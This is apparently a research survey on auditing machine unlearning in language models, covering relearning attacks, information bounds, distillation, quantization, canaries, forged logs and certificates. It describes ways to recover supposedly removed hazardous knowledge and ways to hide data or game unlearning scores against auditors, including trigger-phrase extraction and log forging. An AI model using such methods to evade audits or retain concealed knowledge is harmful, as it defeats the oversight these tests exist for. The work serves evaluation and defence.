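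Deeb and Roger tested three methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: gradient ascent on F combined with ordinary training on R, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. For dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the attack restored at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

The results were different for invented birthdays. The researchers fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years and then unlearned them. The attack still recovered most of the answers after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. That may be almost no recovery, because 35% of an accuracy of 90% is 31.5%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2% after the same attack.

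Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes to a model that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as *TOFU* that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from the original training.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether the attack could recover birthdays they had deliberately hidden in the weights. They taught the model the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then ran unlearning while freezing the first half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays stayed unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

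The test depends heavily on the facts being independent. In an early version of the study, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack seemed to recover the information after all three unlearning methods. A reviewer's question led the researchers to remove the duplicates, and most of the recovery then disappeared for two of the methods.

Independence is harder to establish for real facts. Deeb and Roger had a model that was never trained on the birthdays, but no equivalent for the historical dates, so some of the 88% could come from better guessing. The test also can't be applied to an ability such as programming, because training on part of it improves the rest. A failed attack doesn't prove that the information was removed. If a model stored each fact in a different part of the network, retraining it on four groups of facts might not recover the fifth.

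### From accuracy to bits

Suppose that each test question has four options, and that chance alone decided which one is right. The answer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the attacked model gets 70% of the untouched questions right, the formula for q equally likely answers gives

2 − h(0.3) − 0.3·log₂3 = 2 − 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.64 bits per question.

A group of 157 questions then accounts for at least 101 bits. The facts in the attack are independent of the test answers, so these bits must come from the unlearned weights. They count towards the surviving information I(W';F|R) for the whole forget set. The theorem that limits an attacker's accuracy therefore also gives a lower limit on what the model kept.

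The real amount is probably higher. A model that stores 60% of the answers and picks at random for the rest also scores 70%, but it contains 1.2 bits per question. A four-choice question can reveal at most 2 bits, while a model that stores which year of a given century someone was born in contains 6.6 bits.

Prior knowledge lowers the figure. If someone with R and the attack data, but without the model, could already choose correctly 40% of the time, the inequality for success rates given earlier replaces the formula:

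0.7·log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.3·log₂(0.3/0.6) = 0.27 bits.

The 40% has to be the best anyone could do without the unlearned model. Attacking a retrained model gives only an estimate of this, because a better guessing method might get more out of R.

Sampling error also limits the precision of these estimates. Deeb and Roger tested two groups, or 314 questions, for each result, and put the error at up to 5.5 percentage points either way, so an observed 70% could mean anything from 0.50 to 0.81 bits per question. They also reported results from the best of six passes through the training data and the best learning rate, both chosen by their scores on the test questions, which pushes every score upwards. This may be why the model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2% instead of 25%. Taken literally, that score would imply 0.014 bits per question about facts the model could not have known.

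Recovery also looks larger when measured in accuracy than in bits. If the original model scores 70% and the attacked one 61.6%, the attack has restored 88% of the original accuracy, but the minimum information per question implied by the score is a third lower, at 0.43 bits instead of 0.64.

### Reading a relearning curve as a code length

Final accuracy doesn't measure how much training the attack needed. *Prequential coding* converts the whole relearning curve into bits. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) explains the method with two people, Alice and Bob. To apply it to unlearning, suppose both have the unlearned model and a list of questions about F, but only Alice has the answers.

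1. Alice sends the first answer, compressed with the model's own probabilities. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits.
2. Bob decodes the answer, and both train their copies on it in exactly the same way.
3. They repeat this with each question until Bob has every answer.

The total number of bits is the area under the relearning curve, if the curve plots the model's loss on each new answer against the number of answers seen so far. The model predicts each answer before training on it, so memorizing that answer afterward doesn't lower the total.

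The method works with neural networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used it to compress the labels of MNIST's handwritten digits to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original size.

No code can be shorter on average than the uncertainty it has to resolve, so the average code length is at least H(F|W',R), where F now stands for the answers. Hence

I(W';F|R) ≥ H(F|R) − average code length.

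Suppose F consists of 100 four-choice questions with random answers, or 200 bits in all. The unlearned model starts by guessing, so each of the first ten answers takes 2 bits to encode. The attack gradually undoes the hiding over the next 20 answers, which take 1 bit each on average. The remaining 70 take half a bit each. The total is 20 + 20 + 35 = 75 bits. If that is typical, at least 125 of the 200 bits survived unlearning.

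A model that gives true answers extremely low probabilities would spoil the calculation. If the first ten answers take 10 bits each, the total rises to 155 bits and the limit falls to 45. Alice can avoid this by ignoring the model for the first block and using a code that treats all answers as equally likely, as *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes. This brings the total back to 75 bits.

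Nobody knows H(F|R) for real facts. An auditor could instead use the code length of those facts under a retrained model, but that length is at least H(F|R) on average, so the difference between the two models' code lengths may overstate how much information survived.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use prequential coding for a closely related problem: did fine-tuning teach a model something new, or bring out something it could already do? They subtract the cost of coding the same number of new examples with the final model:

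excess = total code length − n × final loss on new examples.

In the example, the final loss is half a bit per answer, so the excess is 75 − 50 = 25 bits. This is roughly how much information the attack had to supply to stop the model from withholding answers. The total code length, rather than the excess, indicates how much information survived. The excess is zero both for a retrained model whose loss stays at 2 bits per answer and for a model whose loss stays at half a bit because it never withheld anything.

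No one appears to have published a prequential code length for an unlearned model. The closest measure is the *relearning convergence delay* that Tran and Woo (2026) propose in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*. They train the unlearned model on F, measure at every step how far its error on F exceeds the lowest error it will reach, and add up the differences.

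A relearning attack also gives an area under a curve, not a number of bits. The model trains on the same examples that the test scores, so the result again mixes what the model learned during the attack with what was left in its weights. The result also depends on the size of the training steps, because smaller steps stretch the curve without changing what the model knew at the start.

Tran and Woo prove that for a convex loss and gradient descent, the delay is at most the initial excess loss multiplied by the *condition number*. The condition number is the steepest curvature of the loss divided by the shallowest. They design an unlearning method to make both factors large, but raising an upper limit on the delay doesn't guarantee a longer delay. A developer could also increase the condition number, and so slow the attack, without removing anything from the weights.

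### Identical behaviour, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what happens when a model imitates a retrained one almost perfectly. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the material to forget. The retrained model was trained only on the English. In a parallel experiment, models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

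The researchers then used *distillation*, training two student models to match the retrained model's word probabilities on both retained and forgotten material. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. In both cases, the divergence from the retrained model's outputs fell almost to zero.

Finally, they trained both students and the retrained model on the forgotten material for 500 steps. They tried several learning rates and compared the models under whichever rate recovered the most. The student that started from the original weights relearned much faster than the retrained model, while the one that started from random weights relearned at nearly the same speed.

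All three models received the same forgotten data, so the gap must come from what their weights still contained before the attack. An audit of outputs could not have predicted this gap, because the two students behaved almost identically before the attack.

Because a developer who already has a retrained model has no need to imitate it, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed the unwanted ability in each teacher with one of three methods, then trained a student with random initial weights to copy that teacher. Every student relearned the ability more slowly than its teacher, and some came close to the retrained model. The weakest result was for arithmetic after RMU, where the teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best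 teacher.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. They set the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise,

and then repaired the damage by distillation. With α = 0 the student starts as the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as retraining did, with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires someone to find all the unwanted material.

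Information theory explains why the random start helps. A student that starts from random weights learns about F only through its teacher's outputs. If the developer chooses the prompts without using F, the data-processing inequality gives

I(student;F|R) ≤ I(teacher's outputs;F|R).

A student trained to imitate a teacher's outputs does not learn any fact that the teacher's hidden layers record but its last layer does not use. If the student starts from the original weights, it already has the information, and imitation does not train the student to lose it.

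In the experiments, however, the students also processed forgotten text as input, so they could also get information about F from that text. The slow relearning suggests that they got little this way, but the inequality does not rule out that they got more.

The outputs can also carry traits that readers don't notice. For example, a teacher might always decline to name an author's birthplace, but give the word "Kuwait" a probability of 0.2% if the author was born there and 0.1% otherwise. A student trained to match the exact probabilities could learn the fact from a single prompt, while a student that saw only one word sampled from them would get about 0.0001 bits of information about it. Lee and colleagues matched the full probabilities, which can carry much more information than the visible text. Nobody has measured how much information about F those probabilities carried, and slow relearning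 is only indirect evidence that the amount was small.

### Bringing facts back without supplying them

Rounding the weights involves no training, so it avoids the confound. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearned models before and after rounding each weight to 4 bits. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve usefulness kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding. The rounded weights are computed from the unlearned weights alone, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information about F than the unlearned weights did.

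Rounding the weights can recover supposedly forgotten information because unlearning often moves them only slightly. If a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.52 and the rounded values are 0.1 apart, both become 0.5, and the unlearned model becomes a rounded copy of the original. A developer could block this attack by moving the weights further, but that would not prove that the information was gone. Plain gradient ascent seemed to withstand rounding only because it had destroyed the model's usefulness.

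Fine-tuning can also bring facts back when the training data does not mention them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that on-topic data loses most of its advantage when models train for the same number of steps. For questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as on-topic data. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, had suggested that recovery depends on how closely the new data matches the forgotten topic. However, its datasets differed in size and each model trained for a fixed number of passes, so larger datasets meant more training steps.

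Another experiment used the invented authors. The target questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. The first attack trained the model on other questions about the same forgotten authors. The second trained it on questions in the same format as the targets, but about authors the model was allowed to remember. The second attack recovered the forgotten names more effectively after all three unlearning methods tested. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first attack recovered nothing, while the second needed only a few training steps to recover names.

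The on-topic questions contained the forgotten names. One of them asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the matching target question asked for the name of an author born in Kuwait City. So the attack that supplied relevant information recovered less than the one that supplied none. Data in the right format about other people is more useful to an auditor because it recovers more, and any name it recovers must have come from the weights.

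### Predicting which models will relearn

Relearning attacks take time, so several groups have looked for a measurement that predicts the outcome. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 public models that had supposedly forgotten some of the invented authors. They used questions that hinted at an author without naming them, and only those where the model's reply didn't include the name either. They translated the model's intermediate activations into words using an average linear approximation of the later layers. They then counted how often part of the name was among the top ten words.

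The median score was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the retrained model and 1 is the original. The researchers then attacked a sample of the models and applied both remedies for the confound. They trained on some of the forgotten authors and tested on others, and they subtracted whatever a retrained model gained from the same attack.

The score was better at predicting how fast a model would relearn than how much. Its rank correlation with the number of steps to recovery was −0.70, so models with higher scores recovered sooner. Its correlation with the share of answers recovered was only 0.35, and fell to 0.18 among models that had passed the usual output test. For individual facts, the score predicted recovery no better than chance (0.504, where 0.5 is guessing). A low score therefore doesn't assure any one person that the model has forgotten their data.

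Song and colleagues also tried training models to lower the score. The strongest penalty cut it from 0.67 to 0.55, but the attack then recovered 39% of the answers, up from 28%. The training had made the names harder for the measurement to detect without removing them.

Chen and colleagues predict how much a model will recover by looking at which weights unlearning changed. Their score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for F than for R. Across 30 models, higher scores went with less recovery after an attack, with a correlation of −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Without the models made with their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

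Their explanation is that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training data activates its input. If unlearning changes weights whose inputs are activated only by the forgotten text, training on R does not undo those changes. The pruning method therefore sets such weights to zero. In the table at the start of this section, it came closest to the retrained model after the attack, but the pruned model's general usefulness score was 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the retrained model.

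Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, also measure how much unlearning alters a model's sensitivity to small weight changes on different kinds of text. After RMU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's sensitivity changed by 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on harmless text from the same fields, and 0.2% on general text, so RMU affected neighbouring knowledge almost as much as its target. The researchers caution that a large change does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

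### Slow relearning can hide intact knowledge

A model can contain a lot of information behind an obstacle that takes many steps to remove. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, show how to build one. They found that unlearning mostly shifts a model's activations along the few directions in which they vary most, and that relearning easily reverses those shifts. According to their simplified theory, after t steps an attack has undone a share

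1 − e^(−cσ²t)

of the shift along a direction with variance σ², where c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1, thirty steps undo 95% of the shift. If the variance is a hundred times smaller, they undo only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore make their method work along the low-variance directions. They used Deeb and Roger's test on questions about cyberattacks, which the original model answered with 57.6% accuracy. After the relearning attack, a model unlearned with RMU scored 54.6%, and one unlearned with their best combination of methods scored 31.6%. If blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time, at least 0.29 bits per question survived in the RMU model and at least 0.016 in the other.

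But the lower figure does not show that less information survived. According to the formula, 3,000 steps would also undo 95% of the low-variance shift. Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signal along those directions averages out in practice, so a longer attack would also fail. Even if they are right, the weights could still contain information that fine-tuning cannot recover.

Fast relearning is better evidence if there is a suitable comparison. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) retrained classifiers without the forgotten data, then trained both these and the unlearned models on five forgotten examples. Models from two unlearning methods reached 90% accuracy on forgotten test data sooner than the retrained models did. A third method, SCRUB, also recovered within four or five passes, but its accuracy on the retained data was zero, so its speed is weak evidence about usable models.

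*Lost but not erased* (2026) traced faster relearning to a model's earliest layers. Speech models that had learned German and then switched to another language relearned German faster than models that had started with English learned it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers swapped out the earliest layers.

Slow relearning can make a model seem to have lost information it still holds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then went through fine-tuning that deleted some of its rules. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the more slowly the networks relearned the deleted rules, and this slowdown began while linear probes could still read the rules from the activations almost perfectly. At the lowest level of the grammar, a network with random weights learned the rules in very few steps, while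 the fine-tuned networks took longer because they first had to undo the suppression. Relearning time alone would therefore suggest that the fine-tuned networks held less information about the rules than a network that had never seen them.

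## Can tests support a certificate of forgetting?

If a relearning attack recovers a random birthday that appeared nowhere in the attack data, the unlearned model W' must have contained it. If the attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Attacks can therefore only give a lower bound on how much information survives, but a certificate requires an upper bound.

A failed attack puts an upper limit on how often that attack succeeds. Suppose an auditor plants 300 random numbers in the forget set F, runs one fixed attack after unlearning and recovers none of them. If each number survives unlearning independently of the others, the auditor can be 95% confident that this attack recovers fewer than 1% of such numbers. But the lower bound on an attacker's error depends on all the information in the weights, and the test covers only what one attack could extract.

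### Estimating the bits from samples

An auditor might try to estimate the surviving information I(W';F|R) statistically instead of running the attacks. Each observation is then a complete run of drawing a forget set, training, unlearning and recording the weights.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that even lower limits obtained this way must be small. Take any method that turns N observations of two quantities into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution the number is at most the true mutual information with 99% probability. Then for N of 50 or more, the number is at most

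2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96% probability, however large the true value is. After 1,000 runs the ceiling is 27 bits, and after a million it is 47. Showing that 1,000 bits had survived would take about 10¹⁴⁹ runs.

The proof relies on how rarely values repeat in a small sample. Drawing 100 values from a list of a million equally likely ones produces a repeat about 0.5% of the time. A sample without repeats therefore looks the same whether the list has a million entries, with an entropy of 20 bits, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, with an entropy of 1,000 bits. A method that has to be right in both cases can't report much more than 20 bits. The same limit applies to mutual information, because it is never larger than the entropy.

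The theorem applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. It is compatible with the 101 bits calculated earlier for 157 four-choice questions, because that calculation assumed independent answers.

Contrastive estimators such as InfoNCE, which Jeon and colleagues used for their index, have a lower ceiling. The average over the K labels in a batch includes the true label's own score, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most K and the estimate cannot exceed log K, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. This is more than enough for their yes/no label, which carries at most 1 bit, but too little for the content of a biography.

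Upper limits on the remaining information are even harder to establish. Suppose an unlearning procedure erases F in 999 runs out of 1,000 and leaves it fully readable in the other. If F contains a billion bits, an average of a million survive per run, yet an auditor who watches 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) proves that accurate estimates of mutual information from samples are impossible in general for continuous quantities.

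Limits in both directions are possible when each quantity has only a few possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives the number of observations needed to bring the observed frequencies within a total difference ε of the true probabilities, with confidence 1 − α:

n = (2/ε²) · ln((2^(M₁M₂) − 2)/α),

where M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of possible values. For a yes/no fact and an attacker's yes/no guess, 1,127 observations are enough for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. If the second quantity is the weights of a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters, the formula asks for more observations than there are possible models. An auditor can therefore bound the information in a guess, but the weights may contain more than the guess does.

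### Information that nobody can read

Suppose a dishonest developer encrypts a forget set of a million random bits with a 128-bit key and stores the result in the last digits of the weights, where it barely affects the outputs. To someone who has the weights, only the key is missing, so at most 128 bits of uncertainty about F remain. If R reveals nothing about F,

I(W';F|R) ≥ 1,000,000 − 128 = 999,872 bits.

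If the cipher is sound, every probe, prompt and relearning attack will still fail. The encrypted text looks like random digits, so an auditor has no practical way to detect it.

The count changes if the key is random, the same length as F, and used only once. Every possible F then fits the stored digits equally well under some key, so the weights alone contain no information about F. But the weights and the key together contain all million bits. In this case the certificate has to cover everything the developer stores, because the key may be on another machine.

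A reasonable rule would be to count encrypted information unless the certificate names the cipher and explains how the developer destroyed the key. Keys leak and ciphers sometimes break, and then all the information becomes available at once. But data that nobody can read does no harm, and destroying the key is an accepted way to erase an encrypted disk, recognised by the US standards institute NIST.

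That exception should not cover a fact just because the available probes have failed to recover it. Cryptographers have spent years trying to break standard ciphers, but nobody has comparable evidence that a network's accidental encoding of a fact is hard to read.

A developer can also hide a text without encrypting it. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) construct a model that behaves as if it had never seen a document when an auditor feeds it the document's text. Every score based on the probabilities of that text, including loss and perplexity, then shows exactly zero memorization. After a reserved trigger phrase, however, the model outputs the whole document. They also tested the idea on language models with billions of parameters, where a single prompt recovered the text word for word even though the model had passed the standard audits. Hiding text this way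 requires control over training or over how the model is served, which a developer who carries out unlearning usually has.

Che and colleagues also construct the reverse case, in which a secret consists of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and at each step the model gives equal probability to the true token and one decoy. Someone who has the whole model can narrow the secret down to 2⁵⁰ equally likely candidates, so the model contains about 730 of the secret's 780 bits. But the chance of guessing the secret exactly is about one in 10¹⁵. A score based on token probabilities would indicate strong memorization even though nobody can extract the text.

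### What planted secrets can establish

Auditors of differential privacy call planted examples *canaries*. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, then guesses from the trained model which canaries were included. Under ε-differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. An auditor who gets 400 out of 500 right can conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least about 1.2. Even 500 correct guesses out of 500 would show only that ε is at least 5.1.

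In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) adapt the method to unlearning. In each run they pick about half of a set of candidate batches at random, train a model on those batches and R, unlearn those batches, and try to guess from the resulting model which ones they picked. If the unlearning procedure has a pure guarantee of ε, every unlearned model is within ε of the same retrained model. Any two unlearned models are then within 2ε of each other, which limits how often the guesses can be right.

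The audit works well for exposing a certificate whose assumptions have failed. For example, one method corrects the weights using the curvature of the loss, and its guarantee is proved for convex losses. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied it to an image classifier, whose loss is not convex, the audit showed that ε was at least 142.5.

A good audit result is much harder to interpret. For the noisy fine-tuning method of Koloskova and colleagues, the audit's lower limit on ε stayed near zero even when the noise was set for ε = 100,000, a guarantee that permits almost any leak. Either the method protects far better than its proof shows or the attack was too weak to find anything, and we can't tell which from the audit. The gap between the proven ε and the lower limit was smaller, but still large, for two simpler procedures with convex losses. With a proven ε of 100, their highest lower limits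 were 11.1 and 2.3.

When the test is to extract the secret itself, the secret must be hard enough to guess. Suppose the attacker may submit m guesses and succeeds with probability τ, where τ is at most one half. Che and colleagues show that for equally likely secrets, this success contradicts a claimed ε only if each secret has at least

ε·log₂e + log₂(m/τ) bits.

For ε = 10, one guess and a success rate of 5%, the minimum is 18.8 bits. A random six-digit number has 19.9 bits, so it is suitable. A country chosen at random from 200 has only 7.6 bits, so an attacker could name it correctly almost every time without contradicting the claim.

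Results for canaries may not apply to ordinary records, partly because canaries are often unusual enough for a developer to spot. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) used 500 deliberately mislabelled photographs as canaries and tested a defence that filtered out about 75% of them. The measured ε dropped substantially, but a filter that catches mislabelled images does not protect a correctly labelled photograph of a real person. An audit's outcome also depends heavily on which canaries the auditor picks, as *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes.

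A record can also influence a model more when it is repeated. Che and colleagues calculate the most that a record's presence can change any score between 0 and 1 under ε-differential privacy. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.46 for a record that appears once, 0.63 for two copies and 0.99 for ten. A canary planted once therefore reveals little about a biography that appears on ten websites.

### The same weights with or without a record

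A customer who wants proof of deletion might ask to see the new weights or a log of how the developer trained them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a developer who has deleted nothing could provide both.

A training log lists the weights before and after each step, together with the batch of examples used. A verifier checks a step by repeating the calculation and seeing whether the result is close enough to the recorded weights. To hide the use of a record, the developer replaces every batch that contained it with another batch that would have moved the weights by nearly the same amount. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. Their attack has three steps:

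1. Draw a sample of training examples that excludes the deleted record.
2. Assemble many random batches from the sample.
3. Keep the batch whose update comes closest to the recorded one.

Large batches make forging easier, because the average gradient over many random examples varies little from one batch to the next. For a small classifier of handwritten digits and batches of 1,000, the weights after forged steps differed from the recorded weights by about 10⁻⁶. Even when the forged batches were drawn from only a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

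Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can define unlearning by looking at weights, since the same weights can be both "learned" and "unlearned". This is a decisive objection to any definition that requires only that the weights could have come from R. The definition based on probability distributions depends on how likely the weights are when training makes its random choices without using F, whereas a forger picks batches because they imitate the deleted record. Forging therefore makes weights and logs poor evidence of forgetting, but the surviving information is still I(W;F|R) because the published weights are still those of the original model W.

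Later work suggests that careful verifiers could catch many forgeries. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) study how much of the space of possible examples could replace a given record if the gradients must match to within ε. For smooth losses, this volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of input features and r depends on the model. For linear regression r is 2, so with 12 features and ε = 0.01 the volume is on the order of 10⁻¹⁰. A forger who invents replacements would therefore need very unusual examples, which a statistical test on the batches might reveal. Dixit and colleagues also cite Suliman and others, who found that forged batches usually cause larger errors than the normal differences between two computers.

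These results assume that data is spread smoothly over the space of possible examples, but a real dataset often contains near-copies of a record, which can easily substitute for it.

### Proving which procedure ran

A *zero-knowledge proof* can replace the log and is harder to fake. It convinces a verifier that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. In *zkUnlearner*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), the developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data, which prevents later changes. To delete a record, the developer retrains with that record switched off and proves that the new model came from the remaining data.

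A proof of correct arithmetic does not prevent forging if the developer chooses the batches. Wang and colleagues therefore have a verifiable random function choose them, which lets anyone check the choice. For 1,024 records and batches of ten, this reduces the number of batches available to a forger in one pass through the data from about 3 × 10²³ to 103.

Random batches do not help against near-copies of a deleted record, because honest retraining will use those copies too. Wang and colleagues can detect records whose gradients nearly match the deleted one, but they don't settle what to do with them, since the records may belong to other people. If the standard is what information survives, near-copies in R are not a failure of the procedure, because anyone who has R could learn the same facts from them. But if the aim is to protect the person who asked for deletion, the developer should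 have put the copies in F.

The other obstacle is computation time. On a desktop computer, proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, which has about 40 weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one step for a model with a billion weights would take about nine months.

Proving a smaller calculation is more practical. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) consider a company that wants certain data removed from personalised models on phones. Each phone sets a prescribed list of weights to zero, adjusts others by a fixed formula and generates a proof that it did so. For an image classifier, the proof took about two hours and occupied about 400 megabytes. It establishes that the phone made the prescribed edit, but not that the edit removes the information, which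 Maheri and colleagues check only with ordinary accuracy tests.

A proof of execution would be more useful for a procedure that already has a proven limit on surviving information. If that procedure adds noise, the proof must not reveal the noise, since anyone who knew it could subtract it from the weights. The developer must also destroy the noise, the original model and any backups, but no cryptographic proof can show that the developer kept no copies.

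### Four possible certificates

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes a provider who controls the whole training process and may alter the logs or fine-tune the model to pass a test. The table compares four certificates that a provider, honest or not, might offer.

| Certificate | Promise | Protects against | Assumptions | Can an outsider check it? | Cost for a large model |
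|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven bit limit | At most B bits about F survive | Anyone with the weights and R | The conditions of the proof hold, and the noise is secret | The mathematics, yes; the run, only with further evidence | Large loss of accuracy, or private training from the start |
| Measured score | A test score is below a threshold | The attacks in the test | Real attackers do no better, and nobody trained against the test | Yes, with the model, F and often a retrained model | Low, apart from the retrained model |
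| Relearning budget | Little of F returns after a set amount of further training | Attackers who stay within the budget | The test facts represent the rest of F | Yes, with the weights and F | A series of fine-tuning runs |
| Documented retraining | The model came from R alone | Anyone with the new model and R | The records are honest | Only by inspecting the process or repeating it | A full training run |

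Only a proven bit limit leads directly to a lower bound on every attacker's error, but it is also the certificate that developers can least often provide for a large language model. It is most realistic for a small module on top of a network that was never trained on F, where the noise does less damage and a proof of execution is practical.

A score can't certify forgetting if the developer can train the model specifically to score well. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose a score as evidence of deletion. It compares how much unlearning lowers the probability of the answers in F with how much it lowers the probability of those in R. If a method scores badly, they train the model further until the average token in F is about 400 times less likely than before. But the system that answers customers still drafts replies with the original model and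 rejects drafts that the score flags. A provider could therefore show an excellent score while running a model that has forgotten nothing.

Better design can remove some faults in a score. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) observe in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that a membership attack may seem to succeed on a perfectly retrained model because the forgotten examples happen to differ from the unused ones. They repeat the attack with the two groups swapped, which cancels out this difference and gives a retrained model a score of exactly zero. But a model that scores zero on the tested attacks may still be vulnerable to a better one. Goel and colleagues suggest using their own score more modestly, as a warning that a model needs more work before release.

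A relearning budget at least shows how hard the auditor tried. But the budget is hard to choose, because material that stays lost after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning may return after 3,000. Ataee and Triantafillou cite recent work in which a single step brought forgotten material back. For dangerous knowledge that is also in textbooks, a sensible budget is the amount of fine-tuning needed to teach the same material to a model that had never seen it. Beyond that point, an attacker gains nothing by starting with the model that was made to forget. A private address has no such benchmark, so the budget has to reflect how much fine-tuning a determined person could pay for.

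A certificate based on documented retraining makes the clearest claim, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate information. Its weakness is that an outsider has to trust the records, supervise the run or repeat it. Sharded training reduces the computation required to repeat the run because the auditor needs to reproduce only the affected shard.

### What erasure law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the right to erasure, sets no limit in bits and does not mention trained models. A separate article requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with the regulation's principles.

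The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting a person's data from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology.

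This standard is weaker than requiring zero surviving information, because it doesn't cover attacks that nobody is likely to attempt. But it is stricter than a limit on the average, because the likelihood must be insignificant for each person. A per-person limit, or a small ε with a tiny δ, therefore fits the opinion much better than a limit on the total number of bits.

Under the opinion, regulators may also consider how well a model resists membership inference, reconstruction and other known attacks, alongside documentation of how the developer built it. Scores and relearning tests can therefore serve as legal evidence even though they don't prove an upper limit. A relearning budget is closer to the legal wording than a score, because it can measure the resources an attack would need. The test needs repeating as attacks come to require fewer resources.

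In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can decode it but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to do so. The case concerned written comments from shareholders and creditors, not model weights. If the same reasoning applies to the encrypted forget set, a developer who keeps the key has not erased anything.

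In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics in their weights, because simple prompts made the models reproduce them. The music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The ruling does not establish that lyrics are absent when prompts fail to produce them, which is harder to prove than their presence.

Retraining without a record comes closest to the ordinary meaning of erasure, but the new model can still learn the person's data from other copies in R. Article 17 protects that data wherever the developer stores it, so a certificate can satisfy an erasure request only if F includes every copy the person is entitled to have erased.
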